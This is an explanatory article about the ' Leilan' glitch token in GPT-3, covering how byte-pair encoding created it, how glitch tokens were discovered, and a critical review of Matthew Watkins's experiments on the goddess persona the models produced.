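# The " Leilan" glitch token and GPT-3's goddess persona

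## How a game character's name became a GPT token

" Leilan" is a token in the vocabulary of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. In early 2023, the researcher Matthew Watkins found that several versions of the model responded to it by writing about a goddess. The name belongs to a character in the Japanese mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*, and it probably got into the vocabulary by accident, through badly scraped web pages full of the game's character names.

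### Tokens, embeddings and temperature

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or runs of symbols, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. GPT-3 shares its list of 50,257 tokens with its predecessor GPT-2 and with GPT-J, an open model of similar design. A token usually includes the space before a word, so " dragon" and "dragon" are different entries. " Leilan", with its space, is number 50,216.

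Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that is adjusted during training. The list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in GPT-J, and it can be treated as a position in a space with that many dimensions. The positions start out random. During training, the model repeatedly guesses the next token in a passage, and each guess leads to a small correction, so tokens with similar uses gradually move closer together. The model receives only the embedding of " Leilan", not its letters, so it can't sound out the name as a person could.

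To choose the next token, the model gives every token in the list a score, and the software draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors higher scores. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a token that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1, about 4.2 times as likely at 0.7 and some 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. At temperature 0 the software takes the top token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

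Watkins worked mainly with three versions of GPT-3. The base model, davinci, only continues the text it receives, so it may respond to a request for a poem with more requests. OpenAI trained davinci-instruct-beta further to follow instructions. A later version, text-davinci-003, had more of this training, including feedback from human raters, and its replies read like those of a polite assistant.

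### Byte-pair encoding

OpenAI built the token list with an automatic procedure called byte-pair encoding, so nobody chose " Leilan" individually. The procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often. Each merge adds one token to the list, and the procedure stops when the list reaches a size that the designers chose beforehand.

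A toy example shows how a character's name can become a token. Suppose a small text contains " the" forty times and " then" ten times. It also includes a game server's log, with the character name " Vexa" once on each of its thirty lines. The designers allow seven merges, and when pairs are equally common, the one furthest left in the word is merged first.

| Merge | Pair | Times seen | New token |
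|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | " " + "t" | 50 | " t" |
| 2 | " t" + "h" | 50 | " th" |
| 3 | " th" + "e" | 50 | " the" |
| 4 | " " + "V" | 30 | " V" |
| 5 | " V" + "e" | 30 | " Ve" |
| 6 | " Ve" + "x" | 30 | " Vex" |
| 7 | " Vex" + "a" | 30 | " Vexa" |

The made-up name now has its own token, while the ordinary word " then" is still split into two, " the" and "n", because that pair appeared only ten times. Only frequency matters, so a name repeated on enough lines of a single log file can get its own token before a common word does.

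The real list starts with 256 basic symbols (bytes), adds 50,000 merges and ends with a marker for the end of a document. Tokens are numbered in the order of the merges, so " Leilan", number 50,216, was the 49,961st merge and one of the last forty. Watkins (2023), in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, describes the name as "massively overrepresented" in the text behind the vocabulary. That is fair for a character in a mobile game, but the name was still near the bottom of the list.

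### Rarely trained and never trained

A vocabulary stays fixed once it is built, and GPT-3 reused GPT-2's vocabulary although OpenAI trained it on a larger and different collection of text. Strings that were common in the first collection could therefore be rare in the second. Jessica Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, proposed a similar explanation for a family of odd tokens. Many of them looked like text scraped from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs. If OpenAI built the vocabulary from such raw text and then trained the models on cleaner text, the vocabulary would contain tokens that rarely appeared in the models' training data.

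The effect on the embedding depends on whether "hardly ever" means a few times or never. If a token never occurs in training and the model has separate embedding tables for reading tokens and for scoring the next one, the token's reading embedding stays close to its random starting position. GPT-J has separate tables, as a comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* notes. Some other models use one table for both, so the embedding of an unread token still moves, because every prediction pushes down the scores of the tokens that did not come next. In both cases, the embedding carries no information about what the string means.

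When a token occurs only a few times in the training data, its embedding carries some information, but all of it comes from those few passages. If the passages are peculiar, the embedding will be too. Both rare tokens and tokens that never occur can disrupt a model's output, but only the rare ones give the model associations to draw on.

" Leilan" most likely belongs to the second kind. Watkins treats it that way, asking what GPT-3 could have learned from such sparse data. The token's position in GPT-J fits this reading but doesn't prove it. The average GPT-J token lies at a distance of 1.00 from the centre of the embeddings, while " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became the best-known glitch token, lies at 0.063, as if training had barely changed it. " Leilan" is not among the fifty tokens nearest the centre. But GPT-J and GPT-3 learned from different text, and OpenAI has not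 published GPT-3's embeddings, so nobody outside the company can make the same measurement on GPT-3.

### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens by accident. In January 2023 they were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, working on a way to compute prompts that would make a model produce a chosen completion. For this they needed to know how embeddings were arranged, so they clustered those of GPT-2 and GPT-J with k-means, a standard method that groups points around central positions. Most clusters made sense, but when the researchers looked up the token nearest the centre of each one, the same few strings kept appearing, whatever the cluster was about: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint".

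Rumbelow and Watkins were wrong in their first guess, that the glitch tokens had the smallest embeddings, those nearest zero. In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, the tokens lay nearest the centre of the full set of 50,257. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported that in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, they tended to lie as far from the centre as possible. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the embeddings had stayed near their starting values and that the models had started from different ones. Distance from the centre was therefore only a clue to where to look.

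Web searches turned up little about the strings, and the two researchers asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, what they were. ChatGPT could not repeat them, giving back " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". (Both names come from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post, so the second answer is less random than it looks.) With many other tokens, it stalled after the opening quotation mark. They then moved to davinci-instruct-beta, where they could set the temperature to 0, and tried twelve wordings of the request to repeat a string. The model evaded the request, insulted the user, spelled out unrelated words, or produced a different glitch token from the one in the prompt. It often gave different answers to the same prompt, which should not happen at temperature 0. They guessed that several continuations had nearly equal scores,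 so tiny rounding errors decided between them.

To find the rest, they gave all 50,257 tokens to davinci-instruct-beta, and a few thousand failed the repetition test. They fed these to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, which cut the number to 374, then sorted those by hand into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. Most of the second group are word fragments that a model completes instead of repeating, such as "ignty", which becomes "sovereignty". The division is a matter of judgement, and the weird list later grew to 141. Rumbelow and Watkins also ran a cleaner test on GPT-J. After three worked examples of copying, it copied all of 100 ordinary words and all of 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. This shows that a model can copy a meaningless string if its pieces are familiar, but has trouble with a single unfamiliar piece.

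Others have since automated the search. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) analyse the tokenizer, use the model's weights to find tokens that seem undertrained, and confirm them by prompting. Weights alone can reveal the extreme cases. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) charts the embedding sizes in GPT-oss, a model with public weights. About 936 tokens are bunched at very low values, which suggests that they never appeared in training. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer and also has glitch tokens. When asked to repeat one Cyrillic string, it gave a word in Malayalam.

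### The Dragon Cluster

" Leilan" was on the list of 141, but Watkins noticed it because he was prompting text-davinci-003 for poems about " petertodd", a token derived from the username of a Bitcoin developer, and the model kept writing about Leilan instead. On 11 February 2023 he published a Twitter thread on " Leilan", in which he reported that davinci-instruct-beta failed to repeat the token at temperature 0 and traced the name to *Puzzle & Dragons*.

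That identification explained many other strings. "Mechdragon" and "Skydragon" are series of dragons in the game, and "TAMADRA" is one of its rarer monsters. "uyomi" and "aterasu" are the ends of Tsukuyomi and Amaterasu, the Japanese moon and sun deities, both of whom are characters in the game. "Dragonbound" and two Japanese terms, one meaning "dragon caller", also come from the game. Rumbelow and Watkins named the group the Dragon Cluster.

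The list of tokens linked to the game changed as people sent in corrections. "DragonMagazine" was removed because it seems to refer to a magazine about role-playing games. The Japanese for "Zeus" was added because the game has a Zeus with an "awoken" form. The Japanese for "thirty-one" was also added. A reader explained that the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, which advertises 31 flavours, had once sponsored a dungeon in the Japanese version, with characters whose names began with the number.

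Watkins at first counted " Pyrrha" among the characters in *Puzzle & Dragons*, along with Leilan, Skydragon and Tsukuyomi, but the game has no Pyrrha. In a later correction to *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, he wrote that the token more likely came from online writing about the animated series *RWBY*, whose character Pyrrha Nikos is also a warrior. A shared source had seemed plausible because the models often mentioned Pyrrha and Leilan in answer to the same prompts, but names can apparently appear together in a model's output without having come from the same web pages.

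The LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist searched the public sample of WebText, the collection of web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and found about forty documents that mix Japanese and English and look like mangled copies of a wiki or database about the game. One contains a chart of a character's statistics, followed by the words "Compare Reincarnated Leilan with" and a very long list of other characters' names. The list was presumably a drop-down menu before a program stripped out the page's formatting. If every page on the site had such a menu, each name in it would appear once for every character in the game, so a rare word could appear thousands of times without anyone writing a sentence about it.

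The forty documents exist and contain the name, but the account of how they produced the token is an inference. Nostalgebraist extrapolated from them to perhaps a thousand such documents in all of WebText, and said only that OpenAI had "possibly" used WebText to build the tokenizer. Watkins's later account omits the "possibly". It also puts the public sample at 20 per cent of the collection, while nostalgebraist's arithmetic implies about 4 per cent. Neither point weakens the explanation much, because byte-pair encoding would produce odd tokens from pages like these and no other source for " Leilan" has come up.

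The evidence is weaker for the other half of the explanation, that the name was rare in GPT-3's training text. A sceptical commenter on the first post pointed out that OpenAI's description of GPT-2 mentions no separate dataset for the vocabulary, and that the sensible procedure is to build a vocabulary from the same text that will train the model. If OpenAI did that, GPT-2 was trained on the mangled pages too. The explanation could still hold for GPT-3, because its training text was so much larger that a thousand pages would make up very little of it. A model also learns hardly anything from a name in a menu except which other names appear near it, so the problem with " Leilan" may have been as much the uninformative contexts as their small number. Nobody has counted how often the name occurs in GPT-3's training text, which OpenAI has kept private.

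### The character in the game

In *Puzzle & Dragons*, Leilan counts as both a dragon and a god. Her element is fire, and the artwork shows a winged woman with flaming swords. She fights monsters alongside other supernatural beings but has little story beyond that. Watkins found mostly statistics and strategy advice about her online, plus two pieces of fan fiction from 2015 in which she battles Satan.

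Watkins at first thought that Leilan had no source in tradition, but a player of the game pointed out in a comment that she and her siblings represent the four animals of the Chinese constellations. Haku is the white tiger, Meimei the black tortoise, Karin the blue dragon and Leilan the red bird. The same player suggested why only Leilan's name became a glitch token. The other three names are common outside the game, so they would have appeared often enough in a model's training data, and early in the game's history players knew Leilan by another name, Suzaku. No goddess in any traditional mythology is named Leilan. There is an ancient site in Syria called Tell Leilan, but nothing in the game connects the character with Mesopotamia, the Moon or motherhood, the themes that GPT-3 attached to her.

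### The change to ChatGPT

ChatGPT stopped glitching on 14 February 2023, three days after Watkins's thread. Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their first post that OpenAI appeared to have patched it. Watkins kept using the word "patched", which suggests a repair aimed at the tokens they had published. By April, though, he thought the string " petertodd" was probably no longer reaching the model as one token, but as three ordinary ones, " pet", "erto" and "dd". ChatGPT could connect those with the names Peter and Todd, and it began to write verse praising the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd.

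If he had the pieces right, a new tokenizer is a better explanation than a targeted repair. The old vocabulary contains "ertodd" as a single token, also on the glitch list, so a tokenizer using that vocabulary should not have split it in two. A new vocabulary would also remove all the old glitch tokens at once, whether or not OpenAI intended this. GPT-4, which followed in March, has a different vocabulary with no " petertodd" or " Leilan" token. The three GPT-3 models kept the old vocabulary and remained open to the public through the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, where Watkins continued his work.

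## What GPT-3 wrote about " Leilan"

Watkins first gave davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003 the prompt "Please write a poem about Leilan." and collected 250 poems from each at temperature 0.7. Both models described a goddess of the moon, beauty and love, as ChatGPT had done before its tokenizer apparently changed. One davinci-instruct-beta poem has the lines "She has a thousand names / But they are all the same" and calls her a sister to the sun. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* gives no count of how many of the 500 poems mention the moon.

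Some of what GPT-3 wrote about " Leilan" would probably have appeared with any woman's name. In a January 2024 follow-up, *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, Watkins recalled asking text-davinci-003 for poems about names he had made up. The poems usually praised courage if the name sounded male, beauty if it sounded female, and mystery if it sounded like neither. He was prompting casually and gave no counts, but his account suggests that the beauty in the " Leilan" poems needs no special explanation, though the goddess and the moon might.

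### The archetype prompt

To measure how often different themes appeared, Watkins had GPT-3 models complete the prompt "Leilan is the archetype of". An archetype is a character type that recurs across stories and myths, such as the hero or the mother goddess, and Watkins uses the word in the psychologist Carl Jung's sense. He collected 500 completions each from text-davinci-003 and davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0.7 and calculated the share that mentioned each theme. He also ran the prompt on davinci but did not say how many times.

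| Theme | text-davinci-003 | davinci-instruct-beta | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 93% | 67% | 43% |
| Mesopotamia | 87% | 1% | 6% |
| Fertility | 87% | 16% | 8% |
| Motherhood | 66% | 58% | 32% |
| War | 26% | 6% | 15% |
| Love | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| Moon | 8% | 10% | 3% |

With 500 completions, chance moves a percentage by about four points at most, so the larger gaps between the two instruction-following models are not due to chance. But the completions are not independent evidence of what a model learned. Fertility and Mesopotamia are each mentioned in 87% of text-davinci-003's completions, as one would expect if most of them were versions of a single sentence about a Mesopotamian fertility goddess. The high figures show that this model had a fixed answer, not that it had learned more about the name than davinci had.

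Three GPT-3 models described Leilan as a mother goddess but gave her different origins. At temperature 0, text-davinci-003 made her the patron goddess of Uruk, a city in what is now Iraq. Uruk's real patron was Inanna, also called Ishtar. The base model, davinci, called Leilan the "Great Mother Goddess" and the "Queen of Heaven", a title of both Inanna and the Egyptian goddess Isis. At temperature 0, davinci-instruct-beta described her as a Middle Eastern mother goddess, and many of its completions at 0.7 referred to Isis.

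The moon is prominent in the poems but appears in only 3 to 10% of these completions. The request for verse may have prompted it, since moonlight is a stock image in text-davinci-003's poetry, whoever the subject is. In one poem that the model introduced as being about Skydragon, another name from *Puzzle & Dragons*, the moon shines on a shore several lines before Leilan's name appears.

The word "archetype" may also have shaped the answers. When Watkins put " petertodd" in the same kind of sentence at temperature 0, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta produced the anti-hero and text-davinci-003 produced the hero. Those are stock archetypes too, and for a name that sounds female the obvious ones are the mother and the goddess. Running the sentence with other invented women's names would test this. Watkins says his data files include controls with random tokens "where appropriate", but he reports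 no control figures for this prompt.

He does report controls for " petertodd". When he asked text-davinci-003 what would happen if " petertodd" steered human civilisation, almost 60% of the completions mentioned AI or computer algorithms. When he used the invented name "petertogg" in the same question, only about 4% mentioned AI, so the question's wording alone can't explain the difference.

### Was the token in the prompt?

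The archetype prompt may not have contained the glitch token, which includes a space before the name. The phrase "a poem about Leilan" has that space, so the model received token 50,216. But "Leilan is the archetype of" begins with the name. If Watkins sent it exactly as his post prints it, the tokenizer probably split "Leilan" into smaller, ordinary tokens, and the model would have processed it like any other unfamiliar name.

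It remains unknown whether the table describes the glitch token or the name split into smaller tokens, because the printed wording fits both. Watkins usually shows the space when a name is inside quotation marks, which suggests that he would have shown it here. But web pages often drop a space at the start of a line, and the post also prints a one-word prompt, "petertodd", without the space that its token needs. *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* gives prompts from later tests on three smaller models, with the name in quotation marks and the space included, but those tests don't show what GPT-3 received in 2023.

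The goddess also appears in the poems, where the token was certainly present, so there is evidence for her outside the table. But the percentages and much of the evidence for a Mesopotamian connection depend on the table.

### Poems about the wrong name

Watkins's largest experiments with text-davinci-003 used " petertodd" in the prompt and didn't mention Leilan. The model replaced " petertodd" with another name, usually another glitch token, which Watkins calls "transposition" or "deflection". His prompt was a short script in which a helpful and friendly AI assistant is asked for a poem about petertodd and starts to reply, "Sure, here is a poem about". The model then had to supply the name and the poem.

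He ran the script 2,000 times at temperature 0.7. Leilan appeared in 1,042 of the poems (52%), Pyrrha in 488 (24%), Skydragon in 485 (24%) and Tsukuyomi in 168 (8%). Only twelve poems (0.6%) mentioned " petertodd", the name in the request. The post and *′ petertodd’’s last stand* both mistakenly give this as 6%. The counts total more than 2,000 because some poems contained several of the names, like the one that began with Skydragon and ended with Leilan.

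Other glitch tokens also led to substitutions, but Watkins found " petertodd" the most changeable. It could turn into almost any other glitch token, but for months he saw none turn into it. The first exception came in late July 2023, when " petertodd" appeared as a collaborator on Bitcoin in a story about " gmaxwell", a token derived from another Bitcoin developer's username. That substitution, at least, reflected an ordinary association.

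The 2,000 poems all came from one prompt, and even putting quotation marks around the name gave significantly different results. Watkins ran a broader test shortly before 4 January 2024, when OpenAI was due to withdraw the GPT-3 models. He wrote 96 versions of the request, which he called framings, and combined each with 48 types of text, making 4,608 prompts. The framings ranged from "Please write a heartwarming" to threats with sinister cackling, and the types of text included psalms, obituaries, knock-knock jokes and YouTube comments. For each prompt, he recorded the five highest-scoring tokens to follow "here is a [type of text] about", instead of collecting whole texts.

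He then turned the scores into what he called quasi-probabilities. A token's true probability depends on the scores of all 50,257 tokens. OpenAI's interface returned only five scores, so Watkins calculated as if no other tokens existed, which makes every result too high.

Suppose the five most likely tokens have true probabilities of 20, 12, 8, 6 and 4%. They total 50%, and the other 50,252 tokens share the rest. Rescaling the five to total 100% doubles each figure, to 40, 24, 16, 12 and 8%. The size of the error varies between prompts. If the top five made up 80% of the total and the first had 32%, rescaling would also raise the first to 40%. The order of the five tokens and the ratios between them stay correct within a prompt, but equal scores on two prompts can represent different probabilities. When Watkins compared his figures with 1,000 completions at temperature 1, the true probabilities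 were generally about half as large.

Across all 4,608 prompts, " Skydragon" had an average score of 0.2215 and " Leilan" 0.2168, nearly a tie, followed by " Pyrrha" at 0.1096. Leilan appeared twice as often as Skydragon in the 2,000 poems, but that experiment used a single wording and counted a name anywhere in a poem, whereas this one used several wordings and looked only at the name the model would announce.

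Leilan did stand out in her hundred highest scores, which ranged from 0.687 to 0.902, compared with 0.504 to 0.615 for Skydragon. The rescaling can't have produced this gap, because a score of 0.9 means that a token was nine times as likely as the next four combined. So the model strongly favoured Leilan on some prompts, though a hundred prompts are only about 2% of the set.

Watkins asked GPT-4 to look for patterns in these results, and its summary linked Leilan with positive, uplifting and emotional requests. The averages show that the tone of a request influenced the substitution but didn't determine it. Leilan scored 0.35 when the request was supposed to help with "divinely-inspired plans for world salvation", and 0.15 when it was supposed to help with evil plans for world domination, where Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics, rose to 0.21. But she scored 0.26 for both a "lovely"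 text and one meant to trigger "catastrophic consequences", and 0.24 for a "cruel and disturbing" one, which was still slightly above her overall average.

### The contrast with " petertodd"

In the two earlier models, " petertodd" led to much darker writing than " Leilan" did. Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta 250 times which Bible character was most closely related to " petertodd", and it named Satan 75 times. Asked the same about *The Lord of the Rings*, it named Sauron 78 times, and for Harry Potter it named Voldemort 89 times, though it also named the kindly Dumbledore 25 times. The answers from text-davinci-003 were milder, such as the priest Melchizedek and the robot C-3PO. In davinci's animal tales, a story about " petertodd" and a duck was likely to include the Devil, torture or at least a fight, while one about Leilan and a duck was more likely to have a girl nurse the wounded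 bird back to health. Watkins gives no counts for this comparison. When one prompt contained both names, davinci-instruct-beta often wrote about twin deities of light and dark who had fallen out after living in harmony, while text-davinci-003 often made them allies. A prompt for a tale about two characters invites some relationship between them, and estranged twins are an old plot. One version was set in the world of *My Little Pony*, a cartoon that already has royal sisters of the sun and moon who fall out.

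### Warriors, brothers and a fox

Some of what the models wrote doesn't fit a gentle goddess. War appears in 26% of text-davinci-003's archetype completions and 15% of davinci's, more often than love for both models. A goddess can be associated with both war and motherhood, and Ishtar was a goddess of war and love. But when Watkins gave text-davinci-003 the opening "This is the tale of petertodd and", it switched to a tale of Leilan, and many of these substitutions were not about a goddess at all. In about 20% of them, Leilan was a brave and noble man.

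GPT-3 sometimes gave the name Leilan to more than one character in the same story. A LessWrong reader asked text-davinci-003 for a story about " petertodd" and "ertodd", and it wrote about two brothers, both called Leilan, who raise a storm that destroys everything in its path and are praised for it. Watkins tried a similar prompt and got a brother and sister, both called Leilan, who meet a fox god, also called Leilan. In these stories the name seems to be a label for any magical figure. That makes the 1,042 poems weaker evidence for the goddess persona than one might expect from their number, since a model can use the name in a poem without attaching the same character to it.

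The substitutions may also explain the split between a fierce Leilan and a gentle one. When Watkins gave davinci-instruct-beta the words "Who is Leilan", it continued as if he were interviewing the character's creator. He then asked this fictional creator whether Leilan and " petertodd" were the same character. The replies again replaced " petertodd" with Leilan, so they compared Leilan with Leilan. Several said that one was a benevolent goddess and the other a fierce protector or warrior. Another said they were the same character and that only the spelling had changed, although the two spellings were identical. A model asked to distinguish two characters with the same name may invent a difference, so these replies are poor evidence that it had stored two sides of her. The war themes in the archetype completions are better evidence, because that prompt contained only one name.

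### Where the themes may have come from

Watkins suggests that GPT-3 combined several kinds of text. The game pages supplied dragons, gods and a female warrior. The fan fiction, in which Leilan fights Satan beside characters such as Metatron and Pandora, may have supplied a war between light and darkness. Writing about Tell Leilan, the archaeological site in Syria, may have linked the name to Mesopotamia and its goddesses. He also mentions Leilani, a turtle in the game *Animal Crossing*, because sea turtles appeared repeatedly in the outputs.

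The game is the most convincing of these sources. Even a page about the game that told no story could list the name among many gods and goddesses, which would fit "goddess" being the most common theme in all three models. The game doesn't explain the motherhood theme, because its Leilan isn't a mother. Watkins's counts don't include fire, her element in the game, so we can't tell from them whether that detail carried over.

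There is less evidence that fan fiction shaped what GPT-3 wrote about Leilan. The two stories Watkins found would be a tiny part of its training text. They could still matter for a token that rarely appeared there, especially if most of the other pages containing it were menus and statistics. But the struggle between light and darkness is clearest in the tales that pair Leilan with " petertodd", whose villainous associations could have introduced that theme without the fan fiction's Satan.

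The archaeological site Tell Leilan could plausibly explain why GPT-3 associated the token with goddesses. In running text, the site's name contains the exact token, including the leading space, and people in the region worshipped Ishtar for centuries. Watkins thinks it likely that GPT-3 read archaeological writing in which the token appeared near words for such goddesses, though he doesn't quote any. If that writing had shaped the token's meaning in all three models, Mesopotamia should appear regularly in the completions of all three, but it appears in 87% of text-davinci-003's, 6% of davinci's and 1% of davinci-instruct-beta's.

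The theory could still hold if later training made a faint association in davinci dominant in text-davinci-003. But text-davinci-003 also formed strong associations elsewhere that the other models lacked. When Watkins asked what kind of technology went with " Leilan", this time with the space in the prompt, 62% of text-davinci-003's 250 completions mentioned AI, while only 3.2% of davinci-instruct-beta's mentioned AI or robotics. A Syrian excavation is an implausible source for that association. If the tokenizer split the name into pieces in the archetype prompt, the model may simply have treated it as an unfamiliar name from the ancient Near East.

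The site also doesn't explain Leilan's association with the moon. Ishtar's planet was Venus, although Watkins calls her a lunar goddess. The main Mesopotamian moon deity was the god Nanna, or Sin, usually said to be Ishtar's father. A closer candidate is Tsukuyomi, the moon god in *Puzzle & Dragons*, whose name appeared in 168 of the 2,000 substitution poems. If his name and Leilan's often appeared near each other on the game's pages, GPT-3 could have given her some of his associations.

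## The December 2023 interviews and the rival explanations

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. Watkins had known the date for some months, and he used the last weeks to collect as much text in Leilan's voice as he could. He saw no good substitute for GPT-3, because the base version of GPT-4 was closed to outside researchers and he thought GPT-2 and GPT-J were too shallow to show the behaviour reliably.

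He also reasoned in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* that if GPT-3 had learned an internal pattern for a mother goddess, larger models would probably learn one too, but they would have no stray token pointing to it. A large collection of writing in the goddess's voice might help someone find the pattern without the token.

One of the three models, davinci-instruct-beta, had changed before the interviews. In early 2023, when asked to repeat one glitch token, a string of question marks and hyphens, it had answered with the same obscene insult every time. By December it repeated the string correctly in about 97% of runs. Watkins concluded that OpenAI had trained the model further during the year, while a commenter suspected a change in the hardware or software that ran it. In either case, the model used in the interviews was not quite the same as the one that had written the poems that spring.

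### How the interviews worked

Watkins automated the interviews, with GPT-4 asking the questions and GPT-3 answering as " Leilan". Each session began with the same introduction, which presented what followed as the transcript of a podcast from 2026 with a host called K. A program then repeated four steps:

1. It sent the transcript to GPT-4, with instructions to write K's next question.
2. It added the question to the transcript, followed by a new line with the name ′ Leilan’ and a colon, and sent everything to one of the three GPT-3 models.
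3. It took the model's continuation as the answer and deleted anything that ran past it, such as a further question from K.
4. It added the answer to the transcript and returned to the first step.

GPT-4 had instructions to end a session by returning the single word "BAIL" if the answers stayed repetitive, uncooperative or incoherent over three or more questions, or if the text stopped being an interview.

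Both models could process only a limited amount of text at once. When a transcript grew too long, the program replaced part of the middle with the words "corrupted text" in brackets. It kept the introduction, the first few exchanges and the latest ones, and left at least 750 tokens for the answer. Every prompt to GPT-3 therefore included the introduction, however long the session lasted.

The instructions described K as warm, playful and open-minded, with experience of yoga, meditation and psychedelics and wide knowledge of mythology and religion. In later sessions GPT-4 played an art therapist or a "utopiographer", who asked about an ideal future society. In the final hours Watkins asked the questions himself. The exercise produced more than 6,000 pages, which he doubted he would ever finish reading.

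The base model, davinci, tended to write proclamations. One answer begins "I am the moon-hued queen of the night", and others run on in capital letters or switch into Tibetan, Arabic or Tamil script. The answers from text-davinci-003 read more like a self-help book, with lines such as "We should strive to learn from our mistakes", and sessions with it could go on indefinitely. The davinci-instruct-beta model wrote much like davinci, but unlike text-davinci-003 it tended to end the conversation. When Watkins asked who Leilan really was, one reply described "a fragment of your culture that has emerged into physical existence". More than once, the whole reply was an emoticon of a disapproving stare.

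### What the introduction supplied

The interviews can't show that the token produced a goddess, because the introduction had already described one to GPT-3. According to the introduction, prompts with " Leilan" often led to lunar goddesses, the divine feminine, compassion and a fierce protectiveness towards children. It also included Watkins's theory that a model had inferred archetypes from its training data and that the token had become attached to one of them. K then read out the davinci-instruct-beta poem about a goddess with a thousand names and asked Leilan to introduce herself.

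Some of the answers repeat this material closely. In one, davinci wrote "I have a thousand names, and they are all the same", which puts the poem in the first person. In another, Leilan wonders why she "and not some other archetype" appeared in the model. Her wish for children and mothers to be safe also has a source in the introduction, though it sounds like a moral outlook of her own.

Watkins used GPT-4 as the interviewer partly so that nobody could accuse a human of asking leading questions, but GPT-4 asked them too. In a session about utopia, it asked whether mindfulness, yoga and meditation might become part of daily life. In reply, text-davinci-003 said Leilan could "certainly envision" this and listed all three practices again in the same order. The same thing happened with questions about other species and architecture.

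Watkins acknowledged much of this. He had designed the introduction to "amplify the signal" he thought he had found in the spring, and he expected the setup to produce interesting text even without a glitch token. He also left open whether he was experiencing pareidolia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns where there are none. His case for a real pattern was that the passages he had read seemed to come from one coherent character, and that this character did not carry over to a different model.

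Coherence is weak evidence when every answer comes after the same description of the character. Watkins would point out that the format also repeated the token throughout the transcript, since it stood before each answer and GPT-4 often addressed Leilan by name. But the token and the description were always present together. To separate their effects, he could have run the same introduction with an invented name, or with "Leilan" written so that the tokenizer split it into pieces. Neither control required access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He reports neither, and he could no longer run them after 4 January.

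### The comparison with GPT-3.5

Soon after the shutdown, Watkins ran the same code on GPT-3.5 models, which use the newer tokenizer, and found that the character "noticeably disintegrated". If the introduction alone had produced the character, one might expect a newer model to play the goddess at least as well, so the result is slight evidence that the token contributed.

But along with a different tokenizer, the GPT-3.5 models had different weights and training, either of which could affect how well a model keeps up a role over a long transcript. The three GPT-3 models shared a tokenizer and still produced very different Leilans, so training alone matters a great deal. Watkins also gives no measure of disintegration and no count of sessions. A fairer comparison would have kept the model fixed and changed only the spelling of the name.

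### Archetypes as directions

Watkins offers an explanation he calls "admittedly vague". He proposes that GPT-3 inferred at least two archetypes from its training text, the Great Mother Goddess and a mixture of Jung's Shadow and Trickster, and that each corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. In his account, the under-trained embeddings of " Leilan" and " petertodd" ended up pointing roughly along those two directions. A prompt containing either token would therefore tilt the output towards the matching archetype, whatever the prompt was about.

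The idea came partly from his work with Joseph Bloom training linear probes on GPT-J. A linear probe is a list of numbers, w, the same length as a token's embedding, e. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the token a score, w·e. Training adjusts w until tokens with some property score higher than tokens without it. Such probes could identify a token's first letter with more than 97% accuracy across 44,634 tokens. Watkins also trained probes to sort tokens by the Tarot card that GPT-4 associated with each one, and found it so easy that he became convinced the embedding space had directions for archetypes.

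The Tarot probes are weaker evidence than they seem. A GPT-J embedding has 4,096 numbers, and a probe with that many adjustable weights can almost always fit any labelling of up to 4,096 tokens, even a random one. A probe therefore has to be judged by its accuracy on tokens outside its training set, which Watkins does not report for the Tarot. He also suspects that characters from Shakespeare or *The Simpsons* would have worked almost as well. If so, a goddess direction would be one of a great many, and finding one would not show that Jung's archetypes have any special place in the model.

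Chance alone is unlikely to have aligned " Leilan" with such a direction. The usual measure of alignment is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In a space of n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. Embeddings in davinci have 12,288 dimensions, so the typical difference is about 0.009, and even the best aligned of 50,257 random starting positions would reach only about 0.04. The introduction to the interviews attributes the alignment to the token's "randomly initialised location", but a footnote in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* gives a better account, in which training text moved the embeddings. For " Leilan" that text was the game pages and perhaps the writing about Tell Leilan, and for " petertodd" it was hostile discussion of the Bitcoin developer, whose technical positions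 were controversial.

Watkins compares the effect of the two tokens to that of a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its output. He took the comparison from *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* (2023), by Alex Turner and colleagues. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, for a word such as "Anger", and subtracted those for a contrasting word such as "Calm". The difference is the steering vector, v. While the model processed an unrelated prompt, they added a multiple of v to its activations at the same layer:

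h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the original activation and c sets the strength. With an anger vector, the model continued harmless prompts with furious text, and with a wedding vector, it wrote about weddings.

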